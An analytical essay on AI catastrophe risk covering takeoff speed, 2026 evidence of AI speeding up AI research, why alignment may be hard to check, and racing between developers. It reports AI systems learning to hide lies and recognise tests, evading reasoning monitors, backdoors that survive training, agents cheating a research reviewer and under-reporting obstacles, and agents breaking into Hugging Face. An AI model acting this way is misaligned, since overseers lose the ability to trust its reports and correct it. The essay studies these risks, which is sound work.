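The same arithmetic applies to the gap between one generation of AI and the next. Developers can test a safety method only on existing systems, and then have to rely on it for the next one. If the new system comes six months later, it will be 1.4 times as capable as the tested one when capability doubles every year, and 64 times when it doubles every month.

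Carlsmith compares this to spotting lies. Parents can usually tell when a small child is lying, but that doesn't prepare them to catch a much cleverer adult. He also worries about training that only appears to fix a problem. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. A slightly more capable successor would probably still get caught now and then, so its developers would learn that the method had stopped working, but a vastly more capable one might never get caught.

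Worse, the test results could improve as this happened. More capable systems are better at predicting which kinds of misbehaviour people will notice, so developers should expect to see less misbehaviour whether or not alignment has improved. Carlsmith adds that developers might conclude that the earlier problems came from a lack of intelligence, which the new system had overcome.

Safety research could speed up too, since AI can help with it. If it sped up as much as the rest of AI research, researchers would do as much safety work between two generations of models as they do now, in less time. But AI is easiest to train on tasks with clear answers, and judging whether a system is honest is not usually such a task, so I expect safety research to gain less from automation than capability research.

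Developers could pause to run more tests before each new generation, but in a fast takeoff a pause would put them further behind their rivals. During a one-month pause, rivals improve by about 6 percent if capability doubles every year, and by 100 percent if it doubles every month. A company with doubts about its system would therefore have a stronger reason to use it anyway, at least internally.

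### Aschenbrenner's objection

Some people think that takeoff speed mostly determines whether AI causes a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, reviewed Carlsmith's argument in *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). He thought people would usually manage to correct a misaligned system. He accepted Carlsmith's 65 percent for Power-seeking but gave Disempowerment only 20 percent, half of Carlsmith's figure.

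He argued that the world is already full of powerful agents whose aims conflict with other people's, such as China and Amazon, and that they keep each other in check. A misaligned AI system would likewise appear in a world with many other AI systems, some of them built for defence. It would also need computing power, which people can physically cut off. Aschenbrenner suggested having the US Navy stop shipments of chips, or firing missiles at data centres. He also thought society was, if anything, too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, officials suspended a vaccine because of extremely rare side effects.

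He saw two ways in which all this could fail. One was "foom", a slang term for an extremely fast takeoff, which would put one system far ahead of everything that might restrain it. The other was that many AI systems would fail in similar ways and deceive people for years while people handed them control of armies and infrastructure. He found this second scenario hard to believe, because the American and Chinese armed forces would have every reason to make their AI systems fight each other rather than cooperate.

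Carlsmith replied that rivalry between AI systems protects people only if people can still compete with those systems. Humans keep one another in check, but this has not protected chimpanzees. He imagined a world run by several powerful AI systems, each trying to get as many clicks as possible for a different website. None of them can defeat the others, but humans have still lost control.

He thought the systems could also fail in similar ways without conspiring. If nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This is a common cause too, but it connects the failures of different AI systems rather than the steps of the argument. He also did not assume that people would reverse every smaller power grab. A system that copied itself across the internet and quietly made money there might become one more problem the world lives with.

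Carlsmith thought gradual progress could still end badly. Climate change was still getting worse when he wrote, although scientists had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and had begun to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s. With AI, people might notice the failures and still not find a solution, or find one that makes systems so much less useful that careless developers don't adopt it. He agreed that a slower takeoff with many competing systems would be some comfort, because humans could bargain with systems that were not yet very powerful. But he thought most such arrangements would be temporary unless somebody solved alignment.

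I think Carlsmith's argument is more convincing, because Aschenbrenner's checks and balances depend on humans having AI they can rely on, which an alignment failure takes away. But Carlsmith underestimates the argument from computing power in the early part of a slow takeoff, when the most capable systems run in a few large data centres.

Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith disagree more about slow takeoffs than about fast ones, so takeoff speed changes their estimates by different amounts. Suppose an extremely fast takeoff has a 10 percent probability and correction would then fail 90 percent of the time. To match Aschenbrenner's overall estimate of 20 percent, correction must fail about 12 percent of the time in all other cases, which is 78 points lower. To match Carlsmith's 40 percent, it must fail about 34 percent of the time, which is 56 points lower. Takeoff speed therefore makes less difference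 to the estimate of someone who worries more about gradual progress.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Until recently, the feedback loop was mostly theoretical. In November 2026 the evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

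The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the company's models had gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

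Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. That motive is reasonable if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

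*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a far larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If half of past progress came from computing power, and that half continues at its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double, since (1 + 3) / 2 = 2. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of software progress takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of faster progress, so she thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate twelve.

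According to Cotra, a naive extrapolation of this acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. But if ten times the labour only doubles the rate of progress, as in her calculation, much of the gain is lost in each pass through the feedback loop. Even with r below 1, a sudden supply of AI labour would speed up research for a while before the effect faded. To distinguish this temporary speed-up from a self-sustaining one, we would need to see whether the pace keeps rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That finding bears more directly on takeoff than the doubling does, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The doubling still surprised some well-informed people. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15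 to 1.3 times this year.

Anthropic has a formal threshold for this kind of progress. As Cotra describes it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

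Early in November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds little to METR's measurements as evidence that a fast takeoff has begun. But it shows that the people with the most information expect the acceleration to continue.

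A month earlier, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research. AI was automating some parts of the work, with humans still involved. But on November 29 the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

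These statements may be compatible. The newspaper describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors, which could be very useful without changing the overall rate of progress much. The October finding deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it comes from a formal assessment, though it may already be out of date. If Anthropic is accelerating and Google is not, bottlenecks differ between companies, and the leader's advantage could grow.

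Progress is still far slower than it would be in a takeoff of less than a year. If capability used to double every twelve months and now doubles every six, a developer with a six-month lead used to have about 1.4 times the capability of its follower and now has twice as much. The evidence makes a fast takeoff more likely than it seemed in 2021, mainly because it shows that the loop is running at one leading company and that nothing has visibly stopped it yet.

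### The shift for each step

The following shifts compare a takeoff of less than a year with one of ten years or more. They are rough judgements.

| Step | Shift from fast takeoff | Plausible range | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 0 points | 0 | Speed matters only after people build such systems |
| Alignment fails | +15 | 0 to +25 | Methods tested on much weaker systems, but faster safety research |
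| Deployed anyway | +5 | −5 to +15 | Waiting costs more, but fewer developers may be at the front |
| Correction fails | +25 | +10 to +50 | Less time, more upheaval, larger leads |

The shift for alignment would be smaller if fast takeoffs tend to happen in worlds where alignment is easy. The range for correction ends below the 78 points in the Aschenbrenner example because that figure is for a more abrupt takeoff, in which a single system appears in a world with nothing comparable to oppose it.

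Suppose a fast takeoff has a probability of 30 percent, and Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 38 percent are the overall rates for the last three steps. Suppose also that the rates are 50.5, 68.5 and 55.5 percent with a fast takeoff, which multiply to 19.2 percent, and 35.5, 63.5 and 30.5 percent with a slow one, which multiply to 6.9 percent. The average of the two products, weighted by the probability of each takeoff, is 10.6 percent, compared with 9.9 percent from multiplying the overall rates. If the gap between fast and slow takeoff in the last step, correction, were 50 points instead of 25, the product for a fast takeoff would be almost five times that for a slow one, and the weighted average would be 11.2 percent.

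## The intrinsic difficulty of alignment

Timelines and takeoff speed affect how much time developers have to align their systems. How much time they need depends on how difficult alignment is, and it could turn out to be routine engineering or a problem that no available method solves. Governments and companies don't control this difficulty, though they can respond to it well or badly.

Alignment could be difficult in two ways. It is *hard to achieve* if few training methods produce systems with the aims their developers intended. If systems with good and bad aims look alike in the tests developers can run, alignment is *hard to check*. A task can be hard in only one of these ways. Opening a combination lock without the code is hard, but you know at once when you have succeeded. Packing a parachute is much easier, but a badly packed one can look fine until it is used.

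### Why good test results may prove little

Carlsmith points out that it is usually easier to build something that works than something that works safely. Engineers made bridges and aeroplanes reliable partly by understanding the physics and designing each part accordingly. But AI developers choose a training process and then have to experiment on the resulting system to learn how it behaves.

Those experiments can't cover everything that happens after release. The world changes, users make requests nobody thought to test, and the system may pick up new knowledge and skills. Carlsmith therefore thinks that developers could misjudge a system even after extensive tests, and even if it was not trying to deceive anyone.

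He also cites an experiment with simulated organisms. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast they replicated, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to stop replicating in the test environment. Ofria then varied the test conditions to make them harder to recognise, and the organisms evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some of them escaped deletion. Selection for good test results was enough to produce organisms that passed the test and replicated quickly elsewhere, even though nothing in the simulation understood the test.

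### Four combinations

Suppose a developer trains one system after another until one passes its safety tests, and releases it. Suppose also that aligned systems always pass. The table shows the probability that the released system is misaligned, using invented figures.

| | Good tests: 1% of misaligned systems pass | Poor tests: 50% of misaligned systems pass |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to achieve: 90% of attempts succeed | 0.1% | 5% |
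| Hard to achieve: 10% of attempts succeed | 8% | 82% |

The last figure can be worked out from 100 attempts. All 10 aligned systems pass, as do 45 of the 90 misaligned ones, so 45 of the 55 systems that pass are misaligned.

If alignment is easy, misaligned systems are rare, and developers with good tests catch nearly all of them. If the tests are poor, nobody can show that most systems are aligned, and the danger comes from the occasional misaligned system that looks like the rest, especially if years of good experience have made people less careful.

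If alignment is hard but the tests are good, the developer needs about nine attempts on average. Many developers would run out of time or money first, so alignment would often fail, but they would know it had. Carlsmith observes that if nobody could build aeroplanes that stayed in the air, we would expect people to avoid flying, not to crash constantly. Developers also have money at stake. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Competition might still push someone to release a system with known faults, but a public record of failure should make release less likely. Researchers can also use good tests to learn which ideas work, so they may eventually solve even a hard problem.

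If alignment is hard and the tests are poor, the developer needs only about two attempts to pass them. The project finishes early and looks like a success, so nothing discourages release. The lack of a good test also makes the system hard to correct. After an accident, engineers could retrain it, but they could not tell whether the retraining had worked or which other systems had the same fault. When a car's brakes fail, by contrast, the manufacturer can identify other cars with the faulty part and confirm that a new part fixes the problem.

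If alignment is hard to achieve, it is therefore more likely to fail, but the next two steps of the argument become, if anything, less likely. If alignment is hard to check, all three steps become more likely, so difficulty in checking is a much stronger common cause.

The table probably makes testing look better than it is. After a failed test, developers usually adjust the system until it passes rather than start over, and Ofria found that this can increase the share of bad systems that get through.

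### Poor tests and deliberate concealment

A fault can also stay hidden because the system conceals it. This is a direct link between the fault and the failure to detect it, not a common cause of both. If one developer got lucky and its system were aligned, that system would have nothing to conceal, but the tests used by that developer and everyone else would be as poor as before.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) examines the problem of poor tests through a plan in which AI agents gradually take over alignment research and help write a safety case (an evidence-based argument that a system is safe) for each new generation of agents. It argues that this plan could convince researchers that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage the work.

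A forum version, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, explains that the errors in such research are correlated because different studies share assumptions and methods, the agents share training data and often weights, and the human researchers share biases. An overall assessment that gets these correlations wrong can be badly mistaken even if every piece of evidence is correct.

Suppose five tests each miss a misaligned system 20 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all five will miss it about 3 times in 10,000. If there is also a 5 percent chance that all five fail because they depend on the same false assumption, the chance that they all miss the system rises to about 5 percent, more than 150 times as high.

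Carlsmith makes the same distinction in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, discussing evaluation failures first and then *scheming*, in which an AI system deliberately deceives people to gain power. The two problems make each other worse, because a system needs less skill to hide a fault from poor tests. Better tests would help with both. Making one system honest would stop it from hiding faults, but would not help anyone check the next system.

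### Faults with a score and research without one

Two experiments from August 2026 suggest that progress on alignment depends heavily on whether researchers can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and compared results. The agents could see their scores on several public tests but not the test questions.

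The best methods closed part of the gap to a perfect score, ranging from 26 percent of it for sycophancy to 96 percent for *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases to simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

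The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers closed 20 percent. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

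The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. An idea that failed to improve results on even one of the public tests received zero overall, and only the agents could notice this and try again.

The methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Scores fell somewhat in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. The samples were small enough that a drop of this size could be chance, so it didn't disqualify a method.

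A further trial came closer to the situation that matters, in which a weaker model has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full training. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only those ten faults and that the gains might not last through extensive further training.

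The researchers also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. Cheating would be harder to spot in work on faults that nobody can score.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested work of that kind by asking which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, a question that no experiment can settle quickly. Ten researchers rated proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and clear preference. Other researchers' ratings agreed with that preference an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best AI model, Claude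 Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time.

On a benchmark this small, a model that guessed would score between 40 and 60 percent about 95 percent of the time, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from luck. Some models changed their answers considerably when the order of the two proposals was reversed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, so broad ability doesn't guarantee this kind of judgement.

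Baig and colleagues found that, before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, about as often as expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent after discussion, counting only preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77 percent when the benchmark was limited to pairs with a large difference in score. Nobody knows whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research, so a model could lose points for being right when the experts were wrong. A reader of the forum post *TASTE* objected that people had only about ten minutes for each proposal and that the models could not search the web, though more time might well have helped both the people and the models.

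Even a task with a score can go wrong if the score measures the wrong thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases from the research organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents often misunderstood the purpose of an alignment task while improving their score on it. A run could produce a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and researchers who read them often formed a mistaken impression.

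### Systems that recognise a test

Developers also learn less from a test if the system knows it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

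The new model's behaviour, meanwhile, looked about the same. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new model and its smaller version scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did.

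An aligned system could recognise a test as easily as a misaligned one, so recognising tests is not in itself a sign of bad aims. But it makes good test results less informative. Suppose a misaligned system would misbehave in 1 of every 20 situations it believed were real. If it believed 100 tests were real, developers would almost certainly see at least one failure. If it recognised 95 of those tests and behaved well in them, the chance of seeing a failure would be only about 23 percent. Running more tests would help only if the system believed some of the new ones were real.

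Awareness of testing is partly a common cause and partly a direct link. It is a common cause because any sufficiently capable system may be able to tell a test from real use, which makes checking harder for every developer. The link is direct when a system uses this knowledge to hide faulty aims, because the fault itself then makes detection harder.

A system can also learn to please a grader without having any long-term plan. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback on the model was negative.

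If behaviour is an unreliable guide, developers could try *interpretability* research, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said his team had turned to a more pragmatic version of this work, which measures progress on testable tasks related to safety problems in today's models. He named Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one influence on his thinking.

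Such tools may catch many faults without explaining a whole model. A full explanation would be the most direct way to make alignment easy to check, but nobody has one yet.

### Which alignment techniques fail together

Developers don't have to rely on one technique, but several will help much more than one only if they fail under different conditions. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- *Human feedback*: people rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
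- *AI feedback*: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong training*: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- *Debate*: two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering*: researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty.
- *Iterated amplification*: a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the combined results.
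- *Scientist AI*: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

They then asked whether each technique has a real chance of failing under seven conditions. Developers might be unwilling to make sacrifices for safety, or capability might become extreme or jump suddenly. Models might become deceptive early in training, or collude with one another. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general. Checking an answer might be no easier than producing one. Finally, models might carry over the wrong lesson from alignment training to new situations.

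| | Cost | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Narrow bad training | Checking is hard | Wrong lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | ? | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
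| Representation engineering | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | Fails |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. Every condition that can defeat human feedback can also defeat the other two, so using all three together adds little protection. All three are vulnerable to early deception, and they are likely to fail together if alignment is hard to check.

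Debate and representation engineering share only one condition, the wrong lesson, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. Whether debate works in practice is still an open question. The two techniques at the bottom of the table avoid most of the conditions but cost the most, and companies that fear falling behind may not pay for them.

These entries are judgements, and some are disputable. For instance, the paper's text describes iterated amplification as open to deception and collusion, but its table does not. "Fails" means only that failure is a real possibility, and the conditions are not equally likely.

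Some experimental evidence supports the general worry. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave a model a hidden fault that appeared only when its instructions contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on good examples and training on deliberately difficult cases could not reliably remove the fault, even when combined. The researchers planted the fault themselves, so the study doesn't show how often such faults arise on their own.

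### The case that training mostly works

Optimists think training mostly gives AI systems the intended aims and people will notice the faults that remain. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith gave some weight to the possibility that AI systems just do what developers train them to do. Soares objected that evolution selected humans very strongly for reproduction, yet humans invented condoms. Carlsmith thought this was weak evidence, because nothing in evolution checked for unwanted goals or adjusted the training when they appeared. He also expected developers to release systems gradually, learn from what went wrong and take back some of a system's powers if necessary.

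The optimists now have more evidence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, and Wen and colleagues concluded that automating this kind of work is already practical. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents closed 97 percent of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, in 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* notes that Jan Leike of Anthropic, one of the study's authors, has recently become more optimistic.

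Developers also report that their products are becoming better aligned. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the company's most aligned so far, better at understanding what users want and at restraining itself. OpenAI tested this partly with a new evaluation modelled on an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident supports the optimists in one respect, since the fault was discovered and OpenAI turned it into a test, but it was discovered only after the agents had attacked another company.

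Most of this evidence is about achieving alignment. Wen and colleagues could measure success because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have. The claim that remaining faults will be detected is harder to support, because we can't infer from a list of known faults how many are undiscovered. In a September update to the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI cautioned that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings. Developers can plant faults in a model and count how many their tests find, but natural faults may be harder to spot than planted ones.

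*Preparing for Automated Alignment* adds that early success might leave little room for error if the methods suddenly stopped working. The optimists are probably right that developers can train away many faults they know how to measure, but the optimists have much less evidence about faults that developers don't know how to measure.

### The shift for each step

The shifts below treat the two kinds of difficulty as separate drivers. They are rough judgements, with plausible ranges in brackets.

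| Step | Shift if alignment is hard to achieve | Shift if alignment is hard to check | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 0 | 0 | Companies already sell capable agents |
| Alignment fails | +45 (+25 to +60) | +20 (+5 to +35) | Fewer methods work, and researchers can't tell which |
| Deployed anyway | −5 (−15 to +5) | +30 (+10 to +45) | Visible faults put people off, hidden ones don't |
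| Correction fails | −2 (−10 to +10) | +20 (+5 to +35) | People are more alert, or can't confirm a repair |

One set of probabilities that fits these shifts is:

| Alignment is | Alignment fails | Deployed anyway | Correction fails | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to achieve, easy to check | 10% | 55% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Easy to achieve, hard to check | 25% | 80% | 48% | 9.6% |
| Hard to achieve, easy to check | 50% | 45% | 26% | 5.9% |
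| Hard to achieve, hard to check | 75% | 80% | 48% | 28.8% |

If the four cases are equally likely, the overall rates match Carlsmith's 40, 65 and 38 percent. The true average is 11.5 percent, while multiplying the overall rates gives 9.9 percent.

The whole difference comes from uncertainty about how hard alignment is to check. If we knew that it was easy to check, the true average would be 3.8 percent, less than the 4.2 percent from multiplying the overall rates for those two cases. If we knew that it was hard to check, both methods would give 19.2 percent.

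The experiments of 2026 make the second case more likely than it seemed in 2021, at least for faults that developers can measure, but they don't rule out the fourth. The two kinds of difficulty are probably also correlated, because developers who don't understand their systems will struggle both to train and to test them. If the first and fourth cases each have a probability of 35 percent and the mixed cases 15 percent each, the true average rises to 13.0 percent, while multiplying the overall rates gives 10.4 percent.

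## Racing between developers and between states

However difficult alignment is, people choose how much time and money to spend on it, and a rival close behind gives them a reason to spend less. *Racing* is competition in which developers or states give up safety for speed because they fear a rival will get ahead. The intensity of a race is the amount of safety they give up for that reason. For example, a company that would test a new system for six months if it had no rivals, but tests it for two because it has them, gives up four months of testing. Two companies that compete fiercely on price but skip no tests are not racing in this sense.

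### A race to build the first AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

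The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping safety precautions. If µ is 2, the most capable team could be ahead of the least capable by twice as much as a team gains from dropping all its precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

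se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution. Adding more teams makes skipping precautions more attractive, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

The table shows the risk of disaster when µ is 2, calculated from the formulas Armstrong and his colleagues derived for three levels of information.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
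|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, risk increases with hostility between teams (e), with the number of teams, and with information, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble by cutting safety. When everyone's capability is public, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to s − Δ, which is worthwhile only if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose safety up to Δ/e without tempting the second team to overtake it.

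There are exceptions. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if capability matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because a weak team that takes risks is then less likely to win.

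### When rivals can respond

The teams in this model choose their safety level once and can't react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what is safe, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises.

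Suppose the firms are tied and exactly at the safe limit, and that going beyond it carries a constant disaster rate. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the disaster rate is below this, lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would do better by racing, whatever its rival did. Above a second threshold, (1 − g)α, it is no longer stable for both firms to race, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival didn't. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

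Between the thresholds, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. So a greater shared danger can make rivals more careful. But safety may already have fallen so far behind that the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up, and so keeps racing.

Information about rivals' progress also helps firms maintain restraint here, the opposite of its effect in the 2013 model. Armstrong's teams could use it only to decide how much risk to take, but these firms can also use it to catch a rival that breaks its word. If firms can hide their internal progress, one can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could help by revealing progress before release.

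Other assumptions lead to bleaker results. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. We can't determine from the mathematics alone which model fits AI companies.

### One incentive, several decisions

Racing can affect every step of the catastrophe argument. A company that designs an agent to act without human approval gets a faster product, but fewer people watch what it does. Competition also favours giving staff and chips to capability work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the same applies to AI labour, so a racing developer would have to make its systems safe with less human and AI labour. Some safety methods also depend on capability staying within a certain range, which a racing developer won't guarantee.

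Once the system is ready, every extra week of testing gives rivals a week to catch up. If the system then misbehaves, the company could lose customers to a competitor by recalling it, or lose its lead by pausing research.

Racing is the clearest of the common causes because the same few executives may make all of these decisions, with the same rivals in mind each time. A fast takeoff affects each step for a different reason, such as alignment because tests go out of date and correction because laws take too long to pass. Racing affects every step for the same reason, which is that a cautious company falls behind its rivals.

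Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, splits that incentive into parts. Suppose *N* companies are developing AI that could cause a catastrophe for all of them. Each will accept another month's delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here *r* is the monthly cost of waiting for profits, κ is how much a one-month lead improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. In Gan's example there are three companies, *r* is 0.25 percent, κ is 7.5 percent and π is one half, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule slowed all three together, they would accept any delay that reduced the hazard by 0.25 percent. None would fall behind the others, and together they would take the whole hazard into account, rather than a third each.

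Gan set κ so that the companies in the model would race at an assumed speed. The 7.5 percent is therefore the contest strength needed to explain a race at that speed, and nobody has measured it.

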